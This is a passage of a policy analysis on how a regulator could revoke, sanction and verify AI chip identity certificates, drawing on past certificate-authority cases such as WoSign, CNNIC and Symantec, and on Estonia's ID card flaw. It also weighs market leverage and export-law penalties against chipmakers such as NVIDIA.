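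The chipmaker should publish every suspension and revocation, with the reason and whether an update can restore the chip. It should also publish when it learned of the problem and when it acted, so outsiders can see how long it took. Commercial secrecy is a weak objection, because a list of only the keys with a problem, like Google's, would not reveal production volumes. The regulator's verifiers should reject attestations if their copy of the list is more than a day or two old, with a short allowance for outages.

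None of this helps if the chipmaker refuses to revoke a stolen key, so the regulator also needs the right to revoke it itself. This is technically easy. A-SIT Plus's software already lets a service check its own revocation list as well as Google's, and a regulator's verifier could likewise reject a chip on either list. Cloud customers would also have to subscribe to the regulator's list, or they would keep accepting the stolen key.

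The regulator may disagree with a revocation. A chipmaker might revoke a customer's chips in a contract dispute or because its government ordered it to. The regulator could then pin those chips, accepting each one by its own stored key. GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, recommends pinning because other keys leaked under the same root can't be used to impersonate a pinned device. The regulator would have to inspect the chips before pinning them, and pinning gives no protection if a thief has the chip's own key.

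Honest owners need a way to keep using chips whose identities nobody can restore. An inspector could confirm that the GPU is present, seal the server and record it in the regulator's register, much as the customer on Intel's forum proposed. The owner would accept repeat visits in place of remote checks. This is cheap for a handful of chips, and the chipmaker could pay if its own flaw exposed the keys. Inspecting a hundred thousand chips would overwhelm most inspectorates, so before a chip model goes on sale, the regulator should ask for proof that it can derive new keys.

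## Choosing a sanction that spares chips already installed

Cancelling one GPU's stolen key affects only that GPU. When a chipmaker's issuing system fails, thousands of identities may be in doubt, and a regulator that refuses them all also refuses genuine chips whose owners did nothing wrong. The number of genuine chips it has to refuse depends mainly on whether anyone can tell which identities are false.

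### How Mozilla scales its response

Mozilla's *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement* sets out minimum responses to failures by CAs that otherwise act responsibly. If a CA has issued hundreds of false website certificates and can list them, Mozilla asks for an incident report and may do no more. If the CA cannot say how many false certificates it issued, Mozilla stops accepting the intermediate and root certificates above them. These guidelines are not binding. Mozilla's staff also consider whether a sanction would hurt users more than the threat, and whether a different sanction would affect fewer people.

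Intent counts as well. Between 2012 and 2015 Mozilla dealt with four CAs whose intermediate certificates ended up in equipment for intercepting encrypted traffic. It blocked the offending certificates every time, but Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015) shows how much its further steps differed:

- Trustwave had knowingly issued two certificates so that a company could intercept traffic on its own network. Mozilla took no further action against Trustwave, but told all CAs to stop the practice.
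- TurkTrust had issued its certificates by mistake. Mozilla held up its application for a new root for about five months while it underwent an extra audit.
- ANSSI, the French government's CA, had certified another part of its own organisation, which then broke the rules. Mozilla limited ANSSI's roots to .fr and 12 other French domains.
- CNNIC, which China's internet regulator oversees, had deliberately certified an Egyptian company without checking how the company would guard the key. Mozilla refused all CNNIC certificates dated 1 April 2015 or later.

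CNNIC received the harshest sanction over a single test certificate valid for 23 days. CNNIC had broken its own published policy and had repeatedly assured Mozilla that it knew the rules.

### Seven sanctions for a chip issuer

A regulator could use a similar range of sanctions against a chipmaker, listed here from mildest to hardest.

| Sanction | Genuine chips that lose recognition | Who bears most of the cost | Fault it suits |
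|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reporting | None | The chipmaker's staff | Late or incomplete incident reports |
| Compulsory logging | None, if the chipmaker logs them all | The chipmaker, which gives up some secrecy | A first, modest failure that raises doubts about what else the chipmaker has signed |
| A new audit by a firm the regulator picks | None | The chipmaker | Weak controls that the last auditor missed |
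| Refusal of one factory's certificate | Every chip certified there | The chips' owners, unless the chipmaker compensates them | A stolen factory key, or false identities that nobody can single out |
| A distrust-after date | Chips certified after that date | The chipmaker, and buyers waiting for new chips | Repeated failures or deception, if the older identities are still credible |
| Transfer of signing to an independent operator | None, if the operator is ready in time | The chipmaker, which pays the operator and opens its production line | Sound chips but unreliable issuing staff or systems |
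| Removal of the root | All of them | The chips' owners | False identities that could be anywhere under the root |

The sanctions are ordered by how much the chipmaker loses, but owners would rank them differently. A distrust-after date doesn't affect the GPUs they already run, whereas a data centre that bought all its GPUs from one factory could fail every check if the regulator refused that factory's certificate.

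NVIDIA's certificates are probably detailed enough for a regulator to single out a factory. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* describes multiple issuers for each manufacturing facility. NVIDIA lists four issuers for one switch tray and publishes a separate fingerprint for each, so a verifier could refuse one and accept the other three.

The regulator should refuse the factory's signing key as well as its certificate. Otherwise the chipmaker could put the same key into a new certificate with a new fingerprint, and the false identities signed with that key would pass again. Mozilla faced a similar loophole when it sanctioned the Chinese CA WoSign. According to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Firefox recognised the affected roots by name, so that the restriction also covered certificates in which other CAs had vouched for them.

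### One million chips and 5,000 surplus identities

The figures in this example are invented. A chipmaker has one million genuine GPUs installed and sells 200,000 a year. One factory certified 120,000 of the installed GPUs. Auditors discover that the factory certified 125,000 identities in all, so 5,000 of them belong to no chip. The factory certifies 12% of new GPUs, or 24,000 a year.

| Sanction | Installed genuine chips refused | New chips refused each year | Surplus identities still accepted |
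|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the root | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Refuse the factory's certificate | 120,000 | 24,000, until the factory has a new issuer | 0 |
| Set a distrust-after date | 0 | 200,000 | 5,000 |
| Refuse only the 5,000, using a complete log | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regulator refuses 200 installed chips for every surplus identity if it removes the root, and 24 if it refuses the factory's certificate. To refuse only the surplus identities, it needs a complete log and a separate record of the keys in finished chips, because from a count it would know that there are 5,000 too many identities but not which ones.

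Incomplete records are still useful. Suppose the record of finished chips has a three-month gap, during which the factory certified 15,000 identities. The regulator can match the other 110,000 identities to real chips and clear them. All 5,000 surplus identities must then be among the 15,000. The regulator refuses all 15,000, including two genuine chips for every surplus identity, until inspectors have found the 10,000 genuine chips.

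Without any such record, inspectors would have to find all 120,000 chips. If one inspector can check 200 a day, the job takes 600 working days, or 30 for a team of 20. The regulator could keep accepting the factory's identities in the meantime. Its count of the chipmaker's GPUs would be off by only about 0.5%, but the 5,000 missing GPUs could all be in one place and form a substantial cluster, so the regulator should start with the sites it trusts least.

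### A cut-off for new chips

Chip owners can't switch issuers as website owners can, so they need a sanction that keeps their existing chips' identities valid. With a distrust-after date, the chipmaker loses recognition only for GPUs it certifies after that date, so data centres keep running. Chips already in a warehouse or on a ship also stay recognised, because the factory certified them before they left.

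The regulator could also apply the date to a single factory. In the example, 24,000 new chips a year would go unrecognized instead of 200,000. The chipmaker might then have another factory certify those chips. That would be acceptable if the first factory's staff or equipment were at fault, but not if head office had ordered the false identities.

Identities issued before the cut-off are a harder problem for chips than for the web, where older certificates expire within months. Google warns that when new rules exempt what already exists, old infrastructure can keep operating under outdated rules "effectively indefinitely". A chip identity may never expire, so the 5,000 surplus identities would continue to pass until somebody found them. A distrust-after date therefore prevents further damage, but somebody still has to search for the identities that are already false.

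It also fails if the regulator relies on the date in the certificate, because the issuer writes that date.

### WoSign's certificates from a Sunday

In 2016 Mozilla caught WoSign exploiting this weakness. CAs were phasing out SHA-1, a hash function that was no longer secure for signatures. The Baseline Requirements banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, and browsers enforced the ban by rejecting SHA-1 certificates with a start date in 2016 or later. Some companies still needed SHA-1 certificates for old equipment, such as payment terminals.

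Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* describes 62 SHA-1 certificates from WoSign with a start date of Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign's staff seemed to issue certificates of this type by hand, almost always during office hours on working days, with fewer at lunchtime. The times on these 62 were spread over the full 24 hours. Mozilla thought it unlikely that staff had worked around the clock that Sunday, and concluded that WoSign had issued the certificates later and backdated them.

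Six of the certificates contained proof in the form of timestamps from public logs, which a CA has to obtain before it signs the final certificate. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* gives the exact times, which were 10 to 28 days after the certificates' start dates. In WoSign's other certificates of the same class, the gap was never more than 51 hours. Three of the six timestamps were from January 2016, so WoSign must have signed those certificates after the ban began. The other three were from 31 December 2015.

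The evidence for the rest was circumstantial, but one related case was striking. Tyro, an Australian payments company, had a SHA-1 certificate from another CA that expired on 7 June 2016. The next day a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro appeared in the logs, issued by StartCom, which WoSign had bought without telling Mozilla. Its start date was 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. Mozilla concluded that Tyro had failed to get a new SHA-1 certificate from its usual supplier and that StartCom had backdated one for it.

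WoSign at first admitted faults in only eight certificates. It blamed a software bug for six, and a researcher had obtained the other two while testing a StartCom service. PKI Consortium (2016), an industry group, reported that WoSign later admitted backdating 64 certificates.

WoSign had offered to issue certificates only for the Chinese market, but Mozilla replied that its users in China needed trustworthy CAs as much as anyone else. Mozilla instead refused any certificate from either company that had a start date after 21 October 2016. It knew WoSign could falsify start dates again, but it expected outsiders to notice, and it threatened to remove the roots immediately and permanently if anyone caught WoSign doing so.

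Google also restricted certificates issued before the start date. In *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*, Whalley (2016) announced that Chrome would accept these older certificates only if they met Chrome's logging policy or belonged to a limited set of known customers' domains. Google planned to reduce these exceptions in later releases until none were left.

### Taking the date from a log

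A chip regulator can use the date the log recorded a certificate instead of the date the chipmaker wrote on it. Suppose the cut-off is 1 March. On 5 March the chipmaker certifies a GPU, backdates the certificate to 20 February and submits it to the log. The log records 5 March, so the regulator refuses the GPU. Monitors would notice if anyone inserted the entry at an earlier point in the log.

Google has based its cut-offs on log timestamps since it distrusted Entrust, and Mozilla chose the earliest log timestamp over the certificate's start date for one of Firefox's revocation checks. Chromium's *Add Chrome Root Store index-based constraints for Merkle Tree Certs* (2026) contains code that would set a cut-off without a date, by having Chrome refuse any certificate above a given position in the issuer's log. In the invented example, the regulator could accept the first 1,005,000 entries and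 nothing later.

All of this requires the chipmaker to have logged its identities before the failure, as Symantec had to do from June 2016. If there is no log, the regulator could freeze a list of existing identities. *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* announced that Mozilla would ask CNNIC for a list of its valid certificates and publish it, so that anyone could recognise a backdated certificate. In *Restrict CNNIC to a whitelist*, Mozilla's rbarnes then asked for a stricter rule, that Firefox accept only the listed certificates, and his colleagues built the list into the browser.

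A frozen list prevents later additions, but CNNIC compiled its own list and could have included false certificates. A chip regulator would have to check the chipmaker's list against independent records. That could take months, so the regulator should obtain a copy on the first day and refuse any later additions.

A chipmaker that expects a cut-off might also certify keys early, with accurate timestamps, and put them into chips afterwards. A stockpile of web certificates loses its value within months, but a stockpiled chip identity would stay useful for as long as its chip. The chipmaker in the example would normally certify about 33,000 GPUs during a 60-day notice period, so a much larger number would be suspicious. The regulator could avoid the problem by announcing the cut-off on the day it takes effect, or by accepting only identities whose chips had already passed their final test.

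### An outside operator on the production line

If the chips are sound but the regulator no longer trusts the chipmaker to certify them, an independent operator could do the signing, as DigiCert did for Symantec's customers. It would have to work inside the factory, probably in these steps:

1. The chip generates its key pair, and the operator's reader collects the public key.
2. The reader sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it. This shows that the device in the test socket has the private key.
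3. The operator checks that the device is a real GPU, for instance by giving it a calculation that only a working GPU of that model could finish in time. Otherwise somebody could wire the socket to a laptop.
4. The operator signs the certificate with a key in its own security module and adds it to the log.

Volume would not be an obstacle, because a chipmaker that sells 200,000 GPUs a year needs only about 550 certificates a day. If the operator's systems fail, the production line can keep running while the finished chips wait for their certificates.

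NVIDIA already combines certificates from two companies in one product. Its switch tray contains a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip. According to *TPM Certificates*, the TPM's manufacturer certifies one of the chip's keys, and NVIDIA's factory-level issuer certifies another, which signs the attestation reports. The precedent is only partial, because the TPM's manufacturer certifies a chip that it made itself, while an operator would certify a chip that another company made.

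The chip might support only the chipmaker's own certificates, like the security chips described in NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*. In that case, the regulator could keep the operator's certificates in its own register. When a GPU sends a report, the verifier would look up the certificate for the GPU's identity key in that register, so the chip would not have to store anything new.

An outside operator could certify keys on a production line if the chipmaker cooperated or the law required it to. But the certificate would not make a key safe if the factory had kept a copy of the chip's secret.

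Requiring two signatures, one from the chipmaker and one from the operator, may work better. The chipmaker would confirm that the chip is its product, and the operator would confirm that it saw one physical chip for each identity. Anyone who wanted a false identity would then need help from both.

### Conditions for readmission

A chipmaker has little reason to repair its systems if it can never return to the acceptance list. Mozilla allowed both CNNIC and WoSign to reapply. CNNIC had to go through the full admission process and, in the meantime, follow the usual rules and undergo the usual audits.

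In *WoSign*, Wilson barred the company from applying before 1 June 2017 and listed what it had to do first. It had to draw up a list of changes and carry them out, and publish a policy forbidding backdating by more than one day. Auditors acceptable to Mozilla had to confirm the changes and test the security of its issuing systems. WoSign also had to log every certificate in at least two logs, one run by Google and another by neither Google nor WoSign.

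WoSign also needed new roots. Its old roots could cross-sign the new ones, but not the reverse, because Mozilla's concerns about the old roots would have extended to any new root that signed them.

WoSign rewrote its issuing software, set up a five-person compliance department and passed a test by Cure53, a security firm that Mozilla had approved. Mozilla's staff then asked whether the same people, managers or processes had produced both this software and a system that Cure53 had tested for StartCom. WoSign said they had not, and Cure53 confirmed that the two systems looked different. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) still scheduled the old roots for complete removal in January 2018.

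For the chipmaker in the example, suitable conditions would be:

- It accounts for all 5,000 surplus identities, including who requested them and what happened to the private keys.
- It stops using the old factory signing keys and creates new ones in front of an auditor the regulator accepts.
- A tester chosen by the regulator examines the issuing software and the production line.
- It submits every new identity to a log run by somebody else.
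- The regulator matches every identity in a trial batch, perhaps the first 20,000 GPUs, to a finished chip.

The regulator also has to decide what to do about chips sold during the sanction. A website whose CA is readmitted can get a new certificate, but these GPUs would still have the identities that the regulator refused. If the sanction lasted 18 months and sales continued as before, there would be 300,000 of them. If the regulator accepted them all on the day of readmission, buyers would learn to ignore the next cut-off. If it never accepted them, it could not check 300,000 working GPUs remotely.

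The regulator could instead accept each chip once an inspector has found it and the chipmaker's new issuer has signed a certificate for the chip's existing key. The chipmaker should pay for this. The regulator should publish the rule together with the cut-off, so that buyers know what they risk by ordering a GPU before the chipmaker is back on the list.

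## Whether refusing its certificates would move a chipmaker

Google pushed Symantec out of the website certificate business by announcing what Chrome would stop accepting. It needed no fine and no court order. The threat worked because of five features of the web:

- Browser makers alone decide which certificates their software accepts.
- A CA's customers need that acceptance, because visitors to their sites otherwise get a warning.
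- The customers can move to another CA cheaply.
- Browser makers bear little of the cost when they refuse a CA.
- Several browser makers usually refuse the same CA at about the same time.

A chip regulator could have the first of these from the start, but the second would require a law. The other three depend on the chip market and on what other countries do, and the regulator would be much weaker on those three than Google was.

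### Who controls the list

Lawmakers once expected governments to decide whose web certificates counted. *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures* (Mueller, 2026) describes a law Utah passed in March 1995 that made a state agency the root CA and let it license private CAs. Washington, Florida, California and Malaysia passed laws based on Utah's. These laws did not give governments control of web certificates, and states ended up as "merely participants" in a system run by private companies. Mueller attributes this to the design of the internet's protocols, the opening of telecommunications markets and the growth of global online trade. Another probable reason is that browsers checked certificates against their makers' lists of trusted CAs, regardless of Utah's law.

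A chip regulator should therefore run the verifier itself or be able to give orders to whoever does. It could then drop a chipmaker's root certificate in an afternoon. If each data centre verified its own chips against its own list of trusted roots, the regulator would have to persuade or compel all of them to remove the certificate.

The chipmaker could retaliate by withholding its revocation answers and its reference values for new firmware, which the regulator still needs. But that would make its own products impossible to verify. If the law requires chips to pass verification, the chipmaker's customers would suffer first and complain to it. Without such a law, withholding the data would do the chipmaker almost no harm.

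### Chips that run without approval

In its first plan for Symantec, Google noted that website owners want every browser to recognise their certificates. A site loses visitors the same day Chrome refuses its certificate, whereas a GPU keeps computing at full speed after a regulator refuses its identity. Its owner might lose customers who rent it for confidential computing, but only if those customers follow the regulator's acceptance list.

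So the second condition holds only where the law makes the sale or operation of a chip depend on a valid attestation. If a regulator refuses a chipmaker's certificates, a rule about sales immediately stops the chipmaker from delivering new chips until the regulator accepts them. A rule about operation makes data-centre owners switch off chips they have already paid for, which affects the chipmaker later, through lost orders and compensation claims. A regulator that mainly wants to change a chipmaker's conduct should prefer the rule about sales, but it would still need some rule about operation to find out where chips are after delivery.

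A government could create some of this need without a general law by renting computing power only from data centres whose chips pass the check. Its influence would be proportional to its spending. But a cloud company could keep verified chips in one hall for the government's work and unverified ones in the next hall for everybody else.

Even a good law wouldn't give a regulator the power over smugglers that browser makers have over attackers. An attacker's false certificate is useless unless browsers accept it, but someone can hide GPUs without the regulator accepting anything. Refusing certificates puts pressure on chipmakers and on owners who obey the law, but it affects smugglers only if it makes chips scarcer.

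### Leaving a CA and leaving NVIDIA

The best evidence on how easily website owners could change CAs is *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, a market study by Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues. They combined a web scan from December 2010 with prices from February 2013. Technically, certificates of the same type were perfect substitutes. The simplest type cost between nothing and $249 a year, and extended-validation certificates cost between $100 and $1,520.

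The market was nevertheless highly concentrated. Symantec, GoDaddy and Comodo together had more than three-quarters of it. Asghari and colleagues measured the concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all sellers' market shares in per cent:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities at the time called a market highly concentrated above 2,500. Website certificates scored 2,729.

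So website owners could leave Symantec even though the market was concentrated, because a rival CA can sign another million certificates at very little extra cost. A rival chipmaker would need factory capacity and memory chips to sell another million GPUs, and NVIDIA has already reserved a great deal of both. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mostly because of multi-year memory contracts. Competitors could presumably have bought some of that supply.

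NVIDIA sells more AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) than anyone else, but its exact share is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, warns in its *AI Chip Sales* database that chip companies don't consistently disclose their sales. The database covers NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for most of the world's AI computing capacity. For most of its estimates, the top of the 90% range is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) gives some idea of who gets the chips that NVIDIA's competitors make.

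| Maker | Who has the chips | As a replacement for NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Mostly Meta and Microsoft, on estimates from 2024 | Open to any buyer, if AMD can make enough |
| Google | Google itself, with sales to outside customers such as Anthropic planned for 2026 | Possible for a few large customers |
| Amazon | Amazon itself | Customers can rent the chips in Amazon's cloud |
| Huawei | Chinese customers, with no sign of large sales elsewhere | Realistic mainly in China |

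Replacing installed GPUs usually means replacing whole servers. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs and each replacement costs $40,000, the chips alone would cost $400 million. A company with 10,000 websites that had to leave its CA in 2013 would have paid at most $15.2 million for new certificates, based on the highest price in the study, and possibly nothing.

Software adds to the cost of switching from NVIDIA. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and engineers have to adapt and test them to run on another maker's chips. It is hard to say how long this takes. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, checked which hardware developers used to train the platform's 4,000 most downloaded models. Their choices varied a lot, and few developers disclosed them. Some evidently manage without NVIDIA, but that doesn't show how much it would cost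 the others to switch.

The largest cloud companies took about a month to put NVIDIA's newest systems, called Vera Rubin, into production, and twice as long for the previous generation. These were expert customers staying with a supplier they knew. Changing supplier would almost certainly take longer, and customers would also have to wait for delivery.

A company still planning a data centre can switch much more easily, since it has no servers to throw away. The regulator therefore has the most influence over new orders, which is another reason to apply a refusal to future sales rather than to installed chips.

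### The cost of a one-month refusal

NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Symantec's certificate business earned $400 million in a year, an amount that NVIDIA's data-centre business took in about every eight hours that quarter.

A threat's force depends on how much of a company's business it covers, so even a large company can be vulnerable. Browser makers could cut Symantec off from practically everybody who used the web, whereas a national regulator controls only the sales in its own country.

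Suppose a regulator governs 5% of NVIDIA's data-centre sales and refuses all new chips for one month. That would affect $1.8 billion of sales, based on worldwide sales of about $35.9 billion a month. On the previous quarter's sales of roughly $89 billion, it would have been $1.5 billion. For comparison, NVIDIA paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in the October quarter through dividends and share purchases.

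But if NVIDIA delivers the $1.8 billion of chips a month late, it loses only the interest on that money, which is about $12 million at 8% a year. The local buyers go without the chips for that month. If a chip earns back its price evenly over three years, they lose about $50 million, or $38 million after the interest they save by paying later. On these assumptions, the regulator does about three times as much damage to companies in its own country as to NVIDIA.

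NVIDIA might not even wait. If chips are scarce, it can sell the refused ones elsewhere. Write *s* for the share of world sales that the regulator governs, *e* for the extra share that buyers elsewhere would take at the same price, and *R* for a month's worldwide sales. The sales NVIDIA loses each month are then

*L* = max(0, *s* − *e*) × *R*.

If buyers elsewhere would take an extra 10%, NVIDIA would lose nothing if a regulator with 5% of the market refused its certificates. There is some reason to think *e* is large at present. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reported that NVIDIA forecasts revenue of $130 billion, give or take 3%, for the quarter to January 2027, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips in China. A company that can grow like this without China would not worry much about losing 5% of its market.

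However, a chipmaker might agree to a cheap demand even if refusing would cost it only a small share of its sales. Suppose the regulator wants a log of chip identities and yearly factory audits, which would cost NVIDIA $50 million a year. If *e* is 4.5%, a one-month refusal would cost NVIDIA 0.5% of its monthly sales, or $179 million. At the company's overall gross margin of about 75%, it would lose around $134 million in gross profit, so agreeing would be cheaper. If every other regulator then asked for the same, those further requests should cost much less, because the regulators could use the same log and audit report.

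By the same arithmetic, a delay to 5% of sales probably wouldn't be enough to make a chipmaker accept an expensive demand, such as the regulator wanting an outside operator on every production line.

### Estonia's identity cards

In 2017 Estonia had to refuse certificates that its own public services depended on, because of a fault in a chip it had not made. Estonian identity cards contain a chip with private keys, which people use to log in and sign documents. Global Voices' *Identity Theft Risk Prompts Estonia to Block the Certificates* (2017) lists prescriptions, voting and bank transfers among the services that rely on digital technology, and reports that 98% of Estonians have a card.

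The chips came from Infineon, a German manufacturer. They generated weak key pairs, so an attacker with enough computing power could work out the private key from the public one. Estonia learned of this in August 2017. The flaw affected about 800,000 ID cards, belonging to more than half of the country's 1.3 million people, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA).

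On 3 November, after Czech researchers published the details, the head of the police and border guard suspended the certificates on 760,000 cards. The cards stayed valid as identity and travel documents, but their owners could not use them online until they renewed the certificates.

Estonia avoided replacing all the cards by offering a software update, which RIA had developed with the certificate company SK ID Solutions and other Estonian firms. Card holders could install it from their own computers, and about 330,000 cards had the update within a month. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) reports that the number had reached 494,000 by the end of March 2018, or 95% of the cards that people used electronically. The state then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards. RIA knew of nobody whose digital identity had been abused.

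This worked well as protection because Estonia could suspend the certificates on its own authority and repair the cards without waiting for new ones. A chip regulator could also suspend certificates, but it probably couldn't repair the chips, since the H100's identity key is fixed in its fuses.

Estonia had much less power over the chipmaker. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the number of affected chips worldwide at a billion or more, so those in Estonia's cards were at most 0.08% of the total. Losing Estonia as a customer would barely have reduced Infineon's revenue.

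The state's legal dispute was with Gemalto, which made the cards. The police and border guard sued it for a contractual penalty of €152 million, as ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* reported. The claim concerned a different fault. Estonia wanted each private key to be generated on the card's chip, but Gemalto had generated keys outside the chips, where somebody might have copied them.

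Gemalto called the sum disproportionate, denied breaching its contract and went to court itself, according to ERR News' *Former ID card manufacturer Gemalto files against PPA*. The head of its local subsidiary claimed he had tried to warn the authorities about the flaw in the summer of 2017. The prime minister and a former president strongly rejected his claim.

The settlement talks involved far smaller amounts. Postimees, an Estonian newspaper, wrote of about €1.5 million, half the direct costs of the crisis, and expected Gemalto to pay roughly €1 million. That is less than 1% of the penalty the police claimed.

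Estonia had bought the cards, so it had a contract to sue under. A chip regulator may never buy a GPU from the company it polices, so any penalty for a factory generating keys in the wrong place would have to come from a law or a licence.

### Regulators acting together

Browser makers compete for users, but they publish their root stores and write common rules for CAs. Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava (2024), in *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet*, give two reasons for this: browser makers all profit when people trust the web enough to shop and bank on it, and a bad CA endangers the users of every browser that accepts it. A browser maker that kept accepting a CA that the others had distrusted would mainly put its own users at risk.

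States have partly the opposite incentive. If five countries refuse NVIDIA's new chips and a sixth doesn't, the sixth may get the chips sooner. Grindal and colleagues point out that even friendly governments usually don't trust each other with the sensitive data that joint security would require. A register of AI chips would reveal where a country's data centres are and how large they are.

Estonia's experience is not encouraging. The faulty chips were also in passports, driving licences and access cards elsewhere, yet ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* (2017) reports that a former Estonian president complained that other countries were staying silent about the flaw.

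Still, a coalition would have more leverage than its members' combined share of sales suggests. Suppose six countries each account for 5% of NVIDIA's sales and, as before, buyers elsewhere would take up to an extra 10%. Any one of the six could refuse NVIDIA's chips without reducing the company's sales. If all six refused, NVIDIA would lose 30% of its monthly sales and recover 10% elsewhere, for a net loss of 20%, or about $7.2 billion.

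Regulators could share audit reports, log entries and evidence about the issuer without sharing their registers of chips or telling each other where the chips are. Browser makers can likewise agree that a CA is careless without knowing which websites people visit in each other's browsers. Regulators would have to agree on a date for refusing the issuer's certificates, though, and each would be tempted to let its own companies stock up on chips first.

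### Were large CAs too big to remove?

After DigiNotar, people who studied the certificate market doubted that browser makers would ever remove a large CA. Comodo, GlobalSign and Verisign had all suffered break-ins and kept their places in the root stores. Verisign's break-in happened in 2010 but became public only in February 2012, when Reuters found it in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

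Asghari and colleagues thought customers understood that browser makers would be "extremely reluctant" to remove a market-leading CA. DigiNotar's customers had to find and replace tens of thousands of certificates in about a week, and a market leader's customers could expect to be spared that. This gave a careful buyer a reason to pay more for a large CA's certificate even if the CA was no more secure. A large CA in turn had less reason to spend money on security, because removal, the worst punishment, was unlikely. The study's evidence on buyers' thinking was anecdotal, drawn from conversations with a few large customers.

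Within about five years of the study, browser makers had removed Symantec, which the study had identified as the market leader. The study was wrong to predict that they wouldn't, but it was largely right about how they would handle a removal, since Symantec's customers had many months to move, while DigiNotar's had days.

If a chip regulator only ever refuses certificates from small chipmakers, data centres will conclude that NVIDIA is the safe choice, and every sanction against a smaller company will make the regulator more dependent on NVIDIA. To avoid this, the regulator needs a sanction it would really use against NVIDIA. Removing NVIDIA's root certificate would disable much of the AI industry in the regulator's own country, so it wouldn't do that. It could more believably threaten to refuse certificates for one new chip model until NVIDIA fixes a particular fault, because owners could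 keep using the chips they already have and the regulator could end the refusal within days of the repair.

Symantec's removal is only limited encouragement, however. Browser makers could wait because other CAs were ready to take over its customers. A long notice period for chips doesn't help much if no other maker can fill the orders before it ends.

### Cloud companies as allies or opponents

NVIDIA's largest customers have more influence on it than most regulators would. In the October quarter, hyperscalers (the companies with the largest data centres) bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, or 56% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If five such companies split the $60.1 billion evenly, each would spend about $12 billion a quarter, compared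 with the $5.4 billion covered by a regulator overseeing 5% of NVIDIA's sales.

These companies have reasons to want an honest issuer, because they sell confidential computing and their customers' data would be at risk if someone could pass off a laptop as a GPU. They also employ engineers who can judge a chipmaker's key handling, and they can write conditions into a purchase contract without waiting for a law.

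The biggest chip buyers would probably oppose the regulator in a real conflict. They own most of the chips that a refusal would affect, and they compete with one another for early deliveries. They also might not want a log of chip identities if it let outsiders estimate their purchases.

A regulator can plan around this by asking large buyers for help before there is a dispute. The buyers could require their suppliers to log every chip identity and revoke stolen keys within days, since this puts little burden on the buyers and protects them too. The regulator would then already have the log if it later needed it. But it shouldn't count on the same buyers to support a ban on new deliveries.

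Google and Amazon are a separate case because they design their own AI chips. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to its own chips. Google could cope with a refusal of NVIDIA's chips better than most companies, and might gain from one once it sells its chips to others. The regulator should take this into account when weighing Google's advice on NVIDIA.

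The regulator also has a harder problem with Google's own chips. Google would be vouching for chips in its own data centres that it might want to hide, whereas when NVIDIA certifies a GPU in a Microsoft data centre, the company that might want to hide the chip is a different one. Threatening to refuse Google's certificates would not solve this, so the regulator would need an outside witness at the factory and more on-site inspections for such chips.

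## Legal powers over chipmakers and conflicts between states

A browser maker can only refuse a CA's certificates, but a state can also fine a company, search its premises, prosecute its managers and decide whether it may sell its product. The Dutch state took control of DigiNotar the day after it learned the extent of the break-in. Such powers could give a chip regulator leverage that refusal alone would not. But a state can also order an issuer to sign something false, or order others to accept certificates they don't trust.

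### Export licences and false statements

The United States has the firmest legal hold on NVIDIA, through its export law. The Commerce Department sets the terms for exports of advanced chips and, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, can block or allow them without asking Congress. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences to sell the H200, an older NVIDIA chip, to China, on conditions that included performance testing by an independent laboratory in the United States before shipment. The testing did not involve the chips' keys, but the requirement put an outside body between the factory and the customer, which is where an independent operator for chip identities would have to work.

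Commerce can also decide on chip exports buyer by buyer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese customers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but that none had shipped.

Commerce could probably add conditions about identities in the same way, such as requiring the chipmaker to log each chip before export and revoke stolen keys within five days. These conditions would not cover chips that stay in the United States or exports that need no licence.

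The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum civil fine for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. A chipmaker that lied to get a licence for 10,000 GPUs at $40,000 each, a $400 million order, could therefore be fined up to $800 million. By comparison, a one-month delay to 5% of NVIDIA's sales would cost the company about $12 million in interest. Anyone who wilfully breaks the law also risks up to 20 years in prison, which may worry the manager in charge of a signing key more than a fine on the company would.

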